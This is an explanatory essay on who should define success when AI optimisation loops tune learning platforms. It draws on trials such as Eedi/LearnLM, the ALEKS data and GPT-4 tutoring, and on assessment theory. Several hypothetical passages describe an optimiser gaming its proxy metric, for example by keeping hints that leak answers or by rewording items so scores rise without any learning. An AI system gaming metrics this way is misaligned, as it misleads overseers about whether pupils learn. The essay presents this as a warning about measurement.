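# Verification versus assessment: who should define success when AI optimises learning platforms

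## What do verification and assessment each check?

Learning platforms set exercises, mark the answers and help students who get stuck. AI systems can now tune these platforms automatically by rewriting hints or reordering lessons and keeping the changes that raise a chosen metric. Software engineers know how to check that such a system does what its specification requires, which they call verification. Educational assessment, which aims to find out what a student knows, is a separate discipline with its own training and methods.

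### One exercise on a maths platform

Eedi is a maths platform used in hundreds of UK secondary schools. Each unit has a few four-option multiple-choice questions, and a pupil who gets the first one wrong receives help. In May and June 2025, the LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi (2025), in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, compared three forms of help with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15. The platform randomly assigned 91 pupils to pre-written hints and 74 to an online chat. Each time a pupil entered the chat, the platform randomly connected them to either a human tutor or LearnLM, a Google language model tuned for teaching. A human tutor read every LearnLM message and could change it before the pupil saw it. Afterwards, the pupil tried the same question again.

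An engineer testing this exercise can confirm that the answer key marks the right option, each wrong option brings up its own hint, the page displays properly on a school tablet, and replies arrive within the specified time. Checking factual accuracy requires someone who knows the maths, but it is the same sort of check. The tutors reviewed every draft they had changed, from a total of 3,617, and found five factual errors.

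Even perfect results on all of this would not show whether the pupil can do the next problem unaided, or could still do it next month. The trial's records of later answers provide part of that information.

| Success rate | Pre-written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with supervising tutor | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% | 33.3% |
| Any question in the unit after the help | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% | 66.7% |
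| First question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% | 25% |

Human tutors beat hints by almost 26 percentage points on the second try, but by only 4.5 points in the next unit. The retry mostly measured whether pupils could finish a question that someone had just talked them through. LearnLM's 5.5-point lead over human tutors in the next unit is uncertain, because its 95% interval (−1.4 to +12.4) includes zero. Nobody tested the pupils a month later, and the design could not have separated the long-term effects of human tutors and LearnLM anyway, because the same pupil could meet one in one session and the other in the next. The LearnLM Team and Eedi recommend that future trials keep each pupil on one kind of help for months and use external, standardised tests.

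### Verification, validation, assessment and impact evaluation

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sketches a standard for testing AI in its *Outline* (2025), which takes its definitions of verification and validation from ISO 9000, the international standard on quality management. Verification checks that what the developers built meets the requirements they started from, while validation checks that it meets the requirements of its intended use. According to NIST, only validation requires insight into the user and the setting. The wording is still unsettled for AI. NIST released *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) and invited comments on both definitions until October 2026.

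Engineers have for decades used validation to check whether a product serves its intended use, and a tutoring product that leaves pupils no wiser fails that check. Engineers are therefore responsible for finding out whether pupils learn, but the concept of validation does not tell them how. They can validate a payroll system by checking whether the right people received the right pay. Validating a learning platform means measuring whether it changed what people know, and no instrument can directly measure a thirteen-year-old's understanding of fractions. NIST's outline accepts that some objectives are hard to turn into testable criteria, and notes that many experts facing this difficulty draw on psychology, anthropology and other social sciences.

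The methods for checking learning come from the field of assessment. The National Research Council's *Knowing What Students Know* (2001), a standard American reference, describes assessment as reasoning from evidence. A teacher or test designer observes what a student says, does or makes in a few situations and infers what the student knows. Specialists call the quality they want to measure but can't observe directly, such as an understanding of fractions, the construct. Validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support a given interpretation of the score, and reliability is how consistent the score would be if the procedure were repeated. Scores also vary for reasons unrelated to knowledge, including which topics came up, the question format and the student's health that day.

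An engineer checks whether an answer key is right, while an assessor uses a pupil's answer to judge what the pupil understands. People may confuse the two because marking a question looks much like checking its key. But a pupil who answers correctly may have understood the topic, guessed with a one-in-four chance of being right, or remembered what the tutor typed a minute earlier. The difference between the two checks is greater with written work. *Constraint-Driven Context Engineering* (2026), which describes an automated marking system for an exam-preparation site in New South Wales, stresses that, beyond correctness, a marker has to judge whether a response satisfies the intent of the curriculum and the expectations of experienced assessors.

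An assessment can show that students know something without showing why. The National Research Council warns that a school with higher scores is not necessarily better, since it may have started with stronger students. Impact evaluations estimate the platform's effect, usually by comparing the assessment results of students who had the platform with those of similar students who did not.

Dang and Nguyen (2026), in *Verified, not generated*, carried out verification, assessment and impact evaluation within one university economics course. A graduate teaching assistant checked AI-generated podcasts, FAQs and study guides against the lecturer's own documents, looking at whether definitions matched the slides and whether the sources justified the quiz answers. That was verification. The final examination, with 50 marks for each half of the course, was the assessment. For the impact evaluation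 they used the fact that only the second half of the course had the materials, and only in 2024/25:

effect = (Part 2 mark − Part 1 mark in 2024/25) − (Part 2 mark − Part 1 mark in 2023/24)

The estimated gain was 2.34 marks out of 50, and the share of marks below the 60% boundary fell by 24.7 percentage points compared with what the earlier year would have predicted. The calculation assumes that the gap between the halves would otherwise have stayed the same. Dang and Nguyen identify the most serious threat to this assumption. Students sat both halves together, so they may have moved revision time towards the half with new materials, which would widen the gap without any extra learning. No group received unchecked materials, so the study cannot show how much the checking contributed.

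Each activity depends on the one before it. If the answer key is wrong, able pupils lose marks and the assessment is worthless, however well its designers chose the questions. A poor assessment in turn spoils even a randomised evaluation. *The Wrong Test* (jonjoncardoso, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 51 studies of ChatGPT's effect on student performance. Nine let students use ChatGPT during the test, 33 did not report whether they did, and only nine clearly prohibited it. Where students could use ChatGPT, the scores partly measure the tool. A sound impact evaluation gives engineers the evidence they need to validate the product.

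### The optimisation loop

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who now runs an education company, released a small program called autoresearch. It improves the training of a small language model without human help. adlrocha, in *Auto-research*, sets out how it works:

1. A person writes one file that prepares the data and computes the score, and a second file of plain-language instructions. The AI agent may not touch the scoring file.
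2. The agent edits the training code.
3. The program trains the small model for exactly five minutes.
4. It scores the result on text that it kept out of training.
5. If the score has improved, the edit stays. If not, the program restores the old code, and the agent tries something else.

This gives about twelve experiments an hour. Kahn (2026) reports in *The Karpathy Loop* that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, which together made the training of a larger model 11% faster. Schmid (2026) reports in *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption* that training time fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80, on code that Karpathy had already carefully tuned. Some critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, a family of automated search methods that AI labs have used for years. He replied that those methods could not write arbitrary code or learn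 from earlier experiments.

He also generalised. The same treatment, he wrote, would work for "any metric you care about that is reasonably efficient to evaluate", or that has a cheaper proxy. Whether learning belongs in that class depends on what made his own metric suitable. Autoresearch minimises bits per byte, a form of what machine-learning researchers call a loss:

bits per byte = −(1/B) × Σ log₂ p(actual next token)

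Here B is the length of the held-back text in bytes, a token is a short chunk of text, and p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that predicts the text better scores lower. The score is calculated from a fixed file in minutes, and it closely matches the researcher's goal of a model that predicts text well. However, adlrocha reports that some of the loop's gains did not reappear in the next session, and Karpathy acknowledged that hundreds of runs against the same text risk fitting that text alone.

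Karpathy's November 2025 essay *Verifiability* names three conditions that make a task easy to optimise: it can be reset, it can be attempted many times efficiently, and an automated process can reward each attempt. Learning meets all three conditions poorly.

Restoring a platform's earlier code does not undo what a pupil has already learned from a lesson. Truong, Goodman and colleagues (2026) note in *A Measurement Science Roadmap* that assessments meant to gauge a student's ability also influence what the student goes on to learn. A platform can use new pupils for each attempt, but it is then comparing different people.

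Waiting for delayed tests would also slow the experiments. If each one had to wait a month, 700 of them in sequence would take 58 years. A platform can run trials side by side, but each trial needs many pupils, because pupils vary far more than training runs do. By the usual formula, a simple trial needs about 1,200 pupils in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 60.7% and 66.2%, the two next-unit rates in the Eedi trial. Detecting a difference of one percentage point takes about 37,000 in each group. A very large platform could run a few such trials at once, but not twelve an hour.

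Software can instantly score a pupil's answers to provide an automatic reward, but the score measures only the answers. Treating it as a measure of learning requires an inference, which assessment is meant to justify.

### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for something one cares about. RM Compare's *Who Gets to Define “Learning” in an AI World?* (2026) mentions several that platforms collect, including clicks, queries, hint requests and revisions to a draft. It warns that people start to optimise such signals because they are easy to collect. RM Compare sells an assessment service, so it has a commercial interest in this warning, but the effect is well known. Goodhart's law holds that a measure which tracked something well tends to stop tracking it once people use it as a target.

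The second-try success rate from the Eedi exercise is ordinarily some evidence of learning, since a pupil who corrects a mistake after a few good questions has probably understood something. If an optimisation loop rewrites the hints and keeps any wording that raises this rate, sooner or later it will try a hint that gives away the answer. Second-try success then rises to nearly 100%, the loop keeps the hint, and pupils reach the next unit knowing no more than before. The engineer's tests still pass, because the hint is accurate and appears on time. A rule against giving away the answer, which LearnLM's instructions included, would block this hint, but the loop could still arrive at a hint that rules out two of the three remaining options.

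### Subject, teaching and assessment

Writing that rule takes some knowledge of teaching, and noticing that success on a second try is a weak sign of learning takes some knowledge of assessment. People often fail to distinguish these from knowledge of the subject and call all three "domain expertise".

The tutors' edits in the Eedi trial show the difference between checking the subject matter and checking the teaching. Tutors changed 926 of LearnLM's drafts, and only five drafts contained a factual error. In 44.3% of the edits they adjusted the pace, often because LearnLM kept asking probing questions after the pupil had run out of patience. In another 19.5% they changed the tone. A mathematician with no classroom experience would have had no reason to change most of these messages.

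Assessment expertise overlaps with teaching, since teachers judge their pupils' understanding every day, but it also includes work that few teachers learn to do. The OECD's *Innovating Assessments to Measure and Support Complex Skills* lists procedures developed over decades in psychometrics, the statistical side of assessment: estimating how precise a score is, linking different versions of a test so that scores are comparable, and checking whether a question works differently for different groups of students. According to the OECD, learning analytics, the analysis of data that platforms collect, currently lacks comparable theory and methods. Lorié and Dadey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Large-Scale Assessment Programs*, describe how experts divide the work of automated scoring for state tests. Scoring experts choose student work that typifies each score point and mark a sample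 by hand, and measurement experts then use that sample to build the automated scorer.

Measurement specialists and AI developers do not yet routinely work together. In its *President's Message* (2026), NCME, the American professional body for educational measurement, makes connecting its members with AI experts a priority for the coming year.

### The argument in premises

Several writers have arrived at parts of the claim that experts must define success. adlrocha argues that choosing what to optimise, and noticing when an agent is gaming the metric, requires domain knowledge and judgement that agents still lack. For El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, ownership of evaluation "cannot sit solely with engineering teams", because evaluations now settle what an AI system may do. Lorié and Dadey want human experts to keep the primary responsibility for defining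 constructs. Their subjects are automated research, AI agents and state testing respectively. Applied to a learning platform, the full argument needs five premises:

1. A platform can meet its specification while its students learn no more than before, or less.
2. An optimisation loop raises whatever number its owners choose, whether or not learning rises with it.
3. Choosing a number that goes on tracking learning under that pressure takes expertise in the subject, in teaching and in assessment.
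4. Nothing cheaper can replace that expertise, whether usage data or an LLM judge (a large language model that scores outputs against written criteria).
5. People who have the expertise judge learning well enough to choose better than the engineers would alone.

**Conclusion:** people with expertise in the subject, in teaching and in assessment must define what the platform counts as success.

A few clear cases would be enough to show that platforms can pass their checks without teaching anything, and that loops can optimise for the wrong metric. The need for all three kinds of expertise is easier to dispute. A team of engineers could adopt an existing standardised test without speaking to a specialist, although specialists would have built the test. Whether a language model can replace the experts depends on how good the models are, so an answer from 2024 may not hold in 2026. Classroom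 experience does not guarantee that experts judge learning well.

The word "must" also needs justifying, because engineers could set the target themselves and leave experts in charge of a held-out measure, a test of learning that the optimiser cannot access and so cannot tune to. If that arrangement protected students equally well, experts would need the power to stop a bad optimisation run, but the case for letting them write the objective would be much weaker.

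## Can a platform pass every check while its students learn less?

Performance is what a student can do during practice, with hints and software available, while learning is what the student can still do later without them. Researchers test learning by asking about the same material after a delay (retention) or by setting problems the student has not practised (transfer). Performance and learning usually rise together, so a teacher can often judge a lesson by how well students did on the exercises. But performance can rise without learning when something other than the student's own thinking produces the right answers.

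Platforms record students' performance constantly but measure their learning only when somebody arranges a test. A platform could therefore mark every answer correctly and deliver every hint on time while its students learned less than before. The largest body of evidence that this has happened comes from a platform that had not added AI tutoring.

### Ten years of maths practice on ALEKS

More than four million students a year use ALEKS, a maths platform owned by the publisher McGraw Hill. It uses students' answers to estimate which topics they have mastered, and chooses their next topics accordingly. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3.2 million ALEKS learning interactions between mid-2015 and autumn 2025, from Grade 5 to college algebra. ALEKS did not add AI tutoring or AI-written hints after chatbots arrived, so any effect of AI had to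 come from tools that students used on their own.

The team compared two kinds of problem. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer within seconds. A graph problem requires the student to read a plot and manipulate it on screen, so there is no text to paste. If students had simply become quicker at maths, or the platform had become easier to use, times should have fallen for both. The model was:

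average log time = topic effect + quarter effect + β × (1 for word problems, 0 for graph problems) × (quarters since ChatGPT's release)

The topic effect accounts for some topics always taking longer, and the quarter effect accounts for changes across the whole platform. β therefore measures the additional change in time spent on word problems each quarter. For college students it was −0.0284, or about 2.8% less time per quarter, which compounds to a 26.9% fall over eleven quarters. The fall was 31.3% in high school and 9.0% in middle school, with no detectable change in Grade 5. Rismanchian and colleagues attribute this pattern to older students doing more of their work unsupervised.

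Students who spend less time may still learn as much if they have found a more efficient way to study, so the team looked at the ALEKS placement test, which more than 400 US colleges use to decide which maths course a new student can enter. Some students take it supervised ("proctored") at a campus testing centre, and others unsupervised. Across 12.2 million responses, unsupervised students' time on word problems fell by 11.6% relative to graph problems, while supervised students' time did not change.

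Students typically take the placement test, practise on the platform, and then take the test again. The retention analysis used the second attempt. One question in thirty is an extra that the software assigns independently of its estimate of the student's level, so the adaptive choice of questions doesn't distort the results. In 6,698 supervised answers to these extra questions, the odds of getting a word problem right fell by 25% relative to graph problems over eleven quarters (odds ratio 0.75, 95% interval 0.56 to 0.98). In 3,223 unsupervised answers, the same estimator showed these relative odds rising by 85%. The p-value for that rise, 0.021, implies an interval from roughly 10% to more than 200%, so its direction is much better established than its size.

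The study's main limitation is that Rismanchian and colleagues did not observe students using AI, but infer it from where and when the changes appeared. The study times and the placement answers also come from different groups of students, so the team could not link any student's AI use to a wrong answer on the test. The supervised result is statistically fragile too. When the team randomly shuffled the word-problem and graph-problem labels, 5.6% of the shuffles produced an effect at least as large as the one observed, or 2.7% when they shuffled only among questions of similar difficulty. Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, although the finding does not make the company's product look good.

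Rismanchian and colleagues argue that a change in curriculum, platform or student intake could not push supervised and unsupervised results in opposite directions. Their argument is persuasive for the unsupervised rise, which is hard to explain without outside help during the test. The supervised fall could still have a separate cause. For example, if pandemic school closures weakened students' reading, scores would fall more on word problems than on graph problems. The team found no earlier trend in the retention data, but those data begin only in mid-2020, about two years before ChatGPT's release.

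### How an optimisation loop would read those answers

Suppose that 60% of students originally answered a word problem correctly. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so they start at 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Applying the two ALEKS estimates gives:

- **Supervised:** 1.5 × 0.75 = 1.125, and 1.125/2.125 = 53% correct
- **Unsupervised:** 1.5 × 1.85 = 2.775, and 2.775/3.775 = 74% correct

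The starting figure is illustrative, and the interval around the supervised estimate would allow anything from 46% to just under 60%. With these central figures, a loop that compared unsupervised answers from one term to the next would record a gain of 14 percentage points while students' unaided success fell by seven. Pooling supervised and unsupervised answers might not reveal the fall. About 37% of the responses in the ALEKS timing data were supervised, and with that mix the combined success rate would rise to 66%.

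Platforms can avoid comparing different terms by randomly showing two versions to different students at the same time. The comparison may still be informative if students use chatbots equally with both versions, but it fails when an edit changes how easily students can hand the work to a chatbot. Suppose the loop replaces a graph exercise with a written description of the same problem. More students paste it into a chatbot, the success rate rises, and the loop keeps the edit. An engineer checking the new exercise would find that the answer key is right and the page works.

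Even without a loop, ALEKS estimates what each student knows from their answers. Rismanchian and colleagues warn that it may credit students with knowledge they lack, which would then affect the topics it offers them.

Speed would be no better as a success criterion, because a loop that rewarded it would count the 26.9% fall in study time as an improvement. Such a loop could also reject a tutor that helps students learn. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* describes an experiment with more than 6,000 middle-school students in Hamilton County, Tennessee, on a practice platform called NUMI. The researchers randomly assigned students to practise with or without an AI tutor, and with or without a rule that they master a skill before moving on. A week later, the students took a test on both practised and unpractised material. During practice, students with the AI tutor worked more slowly and attempted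 fewer questions, but answered more accurately. According to FutureEd's *Students Slow Down, Learn More With an AI Tutor*, students learned slightly more when they had the tutor and had to answer correctly three times in a row. A loop maximising questions per hour would probably have discarded that combination.

### A randomised experiment with GPT-4

The ALEKS data cannot show that AI help caused students to learn less. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested this by controlling which students had access to AI. According to their earlier working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, nearly a thousand students in about fifty classes at a Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute maths sessions in autumn 2023. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, students practised, and then they took an exam without notes or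 laptops. Every exam problem was conceptually similar to a practice problem.

The researchers assigned each class to one of three kinds of practice. One group had only textbooks and notes. Another had GPT Base, a chat window similar to ChatGPT that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but had instructions to give hints without revealing the answer. Its prompts also contained the correct solution to each problem and teachers' notes on common mistakes.

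| Average score | Textbook and notes | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice, with any assigned help | 28.4% | 42.1% | 64.5% |
| Exam, without help | 32.1% | 26.7% | 31.7% |

Each figure in the AI columns is the textbook group's average plus that tutor's estimated effect. Relative to the textbook group, GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127%, but its students' exam scores did not differ significantly from the textbook group's.

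A platform that used practice scores to choose between textbooks and GPT Base would have picked GPT Base, and exam scores would have fallen. If GPT Tutor had also been an option, the platform would have picked it and avoided most of the harm. But anyone judging by practice scores would have concluded that GPT Tutor more than doubled students' performance, when the exam showed no gain. Asking the students would not have corrected these mistakes, because those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the exam.

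However, GPT Base would not have passed every engineering check. When the researchers repeatedly asked it for the answers to the practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time. Its wrong answers might have misled students, in which case better verification could have prevented the harm. Bastani and colleagues tested this by comparing problems on which GPT Base made more or fewer mistakes. Logical errors, its most common kind, greatly reduced practice scores but had no clear effect on the matching exam problems. Students' most common message to GPT Base was a request for the answer, and the researchers concluded that students were mainly using it as a "crutch".

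Their model also estimates the effects for problems that GPT Base always solved correctly. Practice scores rise by 36 percentage points and exam scores fall by 3.5, but the exam estimate has a standard error of 2.7 points, so the true effect could easily be zero. The evidence that a perfectly accurate GPT Base would harm students is therefore weaker than the evidence for the headline result. Even so, correcting its errors would have greatly improved practice scores with no sign of a benefit in the exam. This matters more now that AI tutors can be as accurate as LearnLM was in the Eedi trial.

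The exam came straight after practice, so the experiment measured unaided performance on similar problems rather than retention over weeks. Other trials had different results. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) randomly assigned 334 university students to study with or without an AI tutor. Access raised test performance by 0.23 standard deviations, and students with unrestricted access did better than those who had to read on their own first. *One Click Away* describes a two-year trial of Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, in 18 Tennessee middle schools. The tutor was configured to coach students without giving answers. Assignment to the programme raised maths achievement by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, similar to the gains from Khan Academy practice, so the tutor itself may have added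 little.

*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) found only 20 papers with strong causal evidence in a collection of more than 800. Students generally performed better while they had AI, but results were mixed when they later worked alone. Higher scores with AI therefore don't reliably show that students have learned more, though AI help doesn't reliably reduce learning either.

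### Two tutors with contrasting results

*Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, November 2026) describes two studies that Jing Liu of the University of Maryland released together. One followed 6,000 middle-school students in Deer Valley, Arizona, whose schools introduced a maths practice site called Goblins. Teachers chose the problems, and an AI tutor helped students by text, voice and a virtual whiteboard. Students who solved at least two problems a week, more than 50 over the year, scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a year-end standardised test than similar students who used Goblins less or not at all.

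About half the students reached that level of use, which is unusually high for educational software. But the researchers did not randomly assign students to use Goblins more or less, so keener students may have practised more and scored higher. The product's owners might reasonably consider making problems per week their success criterion, but if motivation explains the link, a loop could send reminders that raise the number of problems without improving anyone's maths.

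The other study, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance and Engagement*, was a randomised trial at the University of Maryland. Liu, Sweet and colleagues assigned half of 30 instructors to add an AI assistant to their courses, which had 2,379 students in total. The assistant ran on GPT-4o and drew on materials the instructor had selected. When the team compared sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower with the assistant. Across all courses, they were 0.29 standard deviations lower, though this result was less certain (p < 0.10). Recorded participation in activities such as discussions, assignments and quizzes was 0.90 standard deviations lower.

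The assistant is hard to blame for this because so few students used it. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, reports that only about 15% of the students with access ever used it, and about 40% of those had just one session. If the whole loss of 0.29 standard deviations came through the users, they would have lost about 1.9 standard deviations on average, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 3%. The University of Maryland's *Fall 2025 AI Research Study* summary adds that the findings held even for students who had access but did not use it. Chance differences among the 30 instructors, or changes in how they ran their courses, could have contributed. Only two instructors ended the term with the assistant set to guide students towards answers, so the trial also provides little evidence about more carefully designed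 tutoring.

The Maryland study was better designed to find causes, but the Goblins study had the clearer outcome measure. Course grades can change for reasons unrelated to learning. *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation* (Chirikov, 2026) analysed more than 500,000 grades at a large research university and found substantial inflation in courses with more work that AI could do, such as writing and coding. Participation is also ambiguous. Liu and colleagues expected students to open fewer course pages if the assistant answered their practical questions, and an optimiser rewarded for page views would have counted that convenience as a failure. The drop in assignments and quizzes is more worrying, but participation counts alone cannot show what students learned.

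### Are the students misusing the tools?

One could blame the students for much of this. ALEKS asks them to solve a problem, and those who paste it into a chatbot skip that work. On this view, the measure was sound until students started cheating, and the remedy is better supervision or stricter rules.

This is partly right. The ALEKS success rate did not cause students to use chatbots, and their unsupervised answers would have remained a better guide to their knowledge if they had all worked alone. But the platform still treats a correct answer as showing what the student knows. That inference is unreliable once a chatbot may have written the answer, even if the student is entirely to blame, and an optimiser would use the score regardless.

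Misuse cannot explain every case either. GPT Tutor steered students towards working through the problems, yet they improved greatly in practice and not at all in the exam. The pupils in the Eedi trial also used their tutors as intended, but most of the tutors' lead over written hints had disappeared by the next unit.

An engineer without training in assessment could still suspect that students get help at home and suggest supervised tests. But supervision costs money, and Rismanchian and colleagues warn that requiring it everywhere would burden poorly funded institutions most. They recommend using more problems that students cannot easily hand to a chatbot, but acknowledge that AI systems able to interpret images and operate a browser are changing which problems those are. A platform that used graph problems to measure unaided work would have to keep checking that students were still solving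 them on their own.

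## How do assessment specialists turn "learning" into a measurement?

Even when pupils work alone, a correct answer does not always mean they understand the topic. Suppose a maths platform asks which is larger, 0.65 or 0.3. A pupil who believes that longer decimals are larger picks 0.65 and gets the mark. If the next question compares 0.65 and 0.8, the pupil picks 0.65 again and is wrong. Only the second question reveals the misconception, but an engineer would approve both because each has the right answer key and displays properly.

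### A wrong rule that often works

The belief is common. Steinle and Stacey (2003), in *Exploring the right, probing questions to uncover decimal misconceptions*, analysed 3,531 tests that pupils in Grades 5 to 10 took in 1997. Pupils circled the larger number in each pair of decimals, and two of the pairs closely resemble the example above. Steinle and Stacey sorted the tests by pattern of right and wrong answers, and about 18% fell into groups that generally chose the longer decimal.

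| Share answering correctly | 0.75 or 0.5? | 0.8 or 0.75? |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent experts | 96% | 98% |
| "Longer is larger" | 98% | 1% |
| "Shorter is larger" | 4% | 97% |

The table shows the largest group of each kind and leaves out 1,200 perfect tests. Part of the contrast comes from the sorting, because Steinle and Stacey defined the groups by how pupils answered pairs like these. In *Travelling the Road to Expertise*, Stacey (2005) followed 3,204 pupils at 12 Melbourne schools. Her team's interviews with pupils soon after a test provide separate support, because those with a misconception generally showed the same thinking on other decimal questions. Around 40% of pupils with either wrong rule still had it at their next test, about eight months later on average, and roughly one in six still had it after more than two and a half years.

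Many longer-is-larger pupils read the digits after the point as a separate whole number, so they take 4.63 to mean 4 and 63 parts of unspecified size. According to the University of Melbourne's *Summary of Misconceptions about Decimal Numbers*, lessons that mostly use decimals of equal length do not challenge this belief.

An optimisation loop rewarded for correct answers would make the same omission. Across all 3,531 tests, including the perfect ones, about 81.5% of answers to the first pair in the table were correct, against 74.3% for the second. By replacing the second pair with the first, a loop could record a gain of about seven percentage points without teaching pupils anything. It could also keep the second pair but rewrite 0.8 as 0.80. The answer key would still be right, but a pupil who thinks longer decimals are larger would now compare 80 with 65 and choose correctly.

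### Claim, evidence and task

Assessment specialists have a method called evidence-centred design. Shute's *The Essence of ECD* traces it to Robert Mislevy, Russell Almond and Linda Steinberg, who developed it at the American testing organisation ETS in the late 1990s. They built on the psychologist Samuel Messick's principle that the construct (what the test is meant to measure) should determine the tasks and the scoring. A designer decides what to claim about the pupil, then what evidence would support the claim, and then what tasks would produce that evidence. In practice, designers go back and forth between these steps.

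For the decimals quiz, the claim might be that a pupil can order decimals by place value. Shute calls the list of such skills the competency model. The designer next writes an evidence model, which consists of rules for scoring each answer and a statistical model linking the scores to the claim. The number of correct answers would be poor evidence. On a quiz with equal numbers of both kinds of pair, a longer-is-larger pupil, a shorter-is-larger pupil and a pupil who guesses would all score about 50%, but the pattern of their answers would distinguish them.

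The table above can serve as a simple statistical model. Suppose a teacher thinks a pupil is equally likely to be an apparent expert or to believe that longer is larger. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of the misconception after one answer:

P(misconception | answer) = P(answer | misconception) / [P(answer | misconception) + P(answer | expert)]

After a correct answer on 0.75 and 0.5, the probability is 0.98/(0.98 + 0.96), or 51%, so the teacher has learned almost nothing. After a wrong answer on 0.8 and 0.75, it is 0.99/(0.99 + 0.02), or 98%. That figure is too high, given how Steinle and Stacey formed the groups, and a real pupil might hold neither view. But a teacher can plainly learn more from the second question than from the first.

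Assessment specialists write the tasks last, and small details in them matter. The pair 0.75 and 0.5 turned out to be a flawed item for detecting the belief that shorter decimals are larger. In one group of pupils with this belief, 24% got it right, compared with 4% or fewer on the four other pairs of the same type. Checking the answer key would not have revealed this flaw. Steinle and Stacey suspect that these pupils recognised the numbers as three quarters and a half, and recommend removing the pair from that set.

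Mislevy and Riconscente (2005), in *Evidence-Centered Assessment Design*, compare assessment reasoning to reasoning in a court case. Testimony that the defendant was driving a red car soon after one was stolen supports the charge, but a friend may have lent the defendant a different red car. Similarly, a pupil who correctly says that 0.65 is larger than 0.3 gives evidence of understanding place value, but a pupil who thinks longer decimals are always larger would give the same answer. The designer rules out that explanation by also asking the pupil to compare 0.65 and 0.8, where the longer decimal is smaller.

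The designer has to know how pupils go wrong to think of the alternative explanation. Mislevy and Riconscente say that assessment design draws on expertise in the subject, teaching, task design, psychometrics and, increasingly, technology. Even specialists can lack the relevant knowledge. Stacey describes a British survey that asked 15-year-olds to pick the largest and smallest of 0.625, 0.5, 0.375, 0.25 and 0.125. While 61% identified the largest, only 37% identified the smallest. Pupils who believe that longer decimals are larger get the first question right but choose 0.5 on the second, as 22% did. Another 34% chose 0.625 as the smallest, which suggests they believed that longer decimals are smaller. The survey team did not know this belief existed when the surveys began.

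Stacey's team found the pattern in pupils' answers, and a platform has far more answers to search. Engineers could plausibly discover, without consulting a teacher, that certain questions go together. Explaining why they do is harder, and Stacey's team relied on interviews for that. Once researchers have explained the pattern, software can apply the explanation. Her team built computer games that diagnose a player's misconception during play and choose the next question accordingly. A platform's operators may therefore need specialists most when designing or revising its measures, and much less when running them. That would lower the cost, which Shute calls a primary barrier to evidence-centred design.

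### From an answer to a decision

Validity also depends on how people use a score. The main American professional standards include both interpretation and use in their definition of validity, which Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, describes as a consensus. So a quiz can be called valid only for a stated purpose. The decimals quiz might be good enough for planning tomorrow's lesson but not nearly good enough for deciding whether a nurse can calculate doses.

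Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, turns this into a procedure. People who want to use a score first state every claim that use depends on, then evaluate those claims. *Validation of educational assessments* explains the four inferences that connect a performance to a decision. The table applies them to a decimals quiz used to decide whether a pupil moves on to the next unit.

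| Inference | What it assumes | How it could fail here |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The mark accurately records the performance | The answer key is wrong |
| Generalisation | The pupil would do as well on other questions of this kind | In every pair, the longer number is larger |
| Extrapolation | Test performance reflects performance outside the test | The pupil can compare decimals but not use them to measure |
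| Decision | That performance justifies the action | The pass mark lets through pupils who cannot cope with the next unit |

Verification helps with scoring but provides little evidence for the other three. An engineer could verify the answer key and the quiz would still fail at generalisation if its pairs all favoured the wrong rule.

Extrapolation can fail even when the questions are well chosen. Pupils can get every decimal comparison right by adding zeros and comparing the results as whole numbers, or by comparing digits from left to right. Stacey found that these pupils often had trouble with other decimal tasks. Some may not know that 0.12345 is much closer to 0.12 than to 0.13, or be able to place the numbers on a number line. She therefore calls them "apparent" experts and says that her test overestimates how many pupils understand decimals.

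The final inference depends on values as well as evidence. A strict pass mark makes some pupils repeat work they already understand, while a lenient one lets others move on with a misconception. Statisticians can estimate how often each mistake will happen, but somebody has to decide which is worse. Someone who knows what the next unit requires can judge this better than someone who knows only the score distribution.

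*The interpretation-use argument* notes the complaint that Kane's approach is too flexible to be practical, but favours it because it suits assessments of widely varying complexity. The approach gives engineers no fixed list of tests to run, because the evidence required changes with the claim.

### Measuring too little, or something else

Messick described two general ways a test can go wrong. It can measure too little of the construct (construct underrepresentation), or it can also measure differences unrelated to the construct (construct-irrelevant variance).

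A quiz made up of pairs like 0.65 and 0.3 measures too little, because it leaves out cases in which the longer decimal is the smaller one. If the designer puts the same numbers into a long story about two runners' times, the quiz also measures reading, so pupils who understand decimals but read slowly score too low. Irrelevant factors can also raise scores. When students using ALEKS pasted word problems into chatbots, their results partly reflected access to a chatbot.

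Correcting one problem can cause the other. Adding a number line to the quiz would cover more of the construct, but if pupils have to drag a marker across a small screen, their scores will depend partly on how well they can drag it. Mislevy and Riconscente advise designers to list the additional skills a task demands and decide whether to assume, measure or avoid them. Shute makes a similar point with the tennis player Rafael Nadal, who won far more on clay than on grass. Testing him only on clay would overestimate his overall ability, and testing him only on grass would underestimate it.

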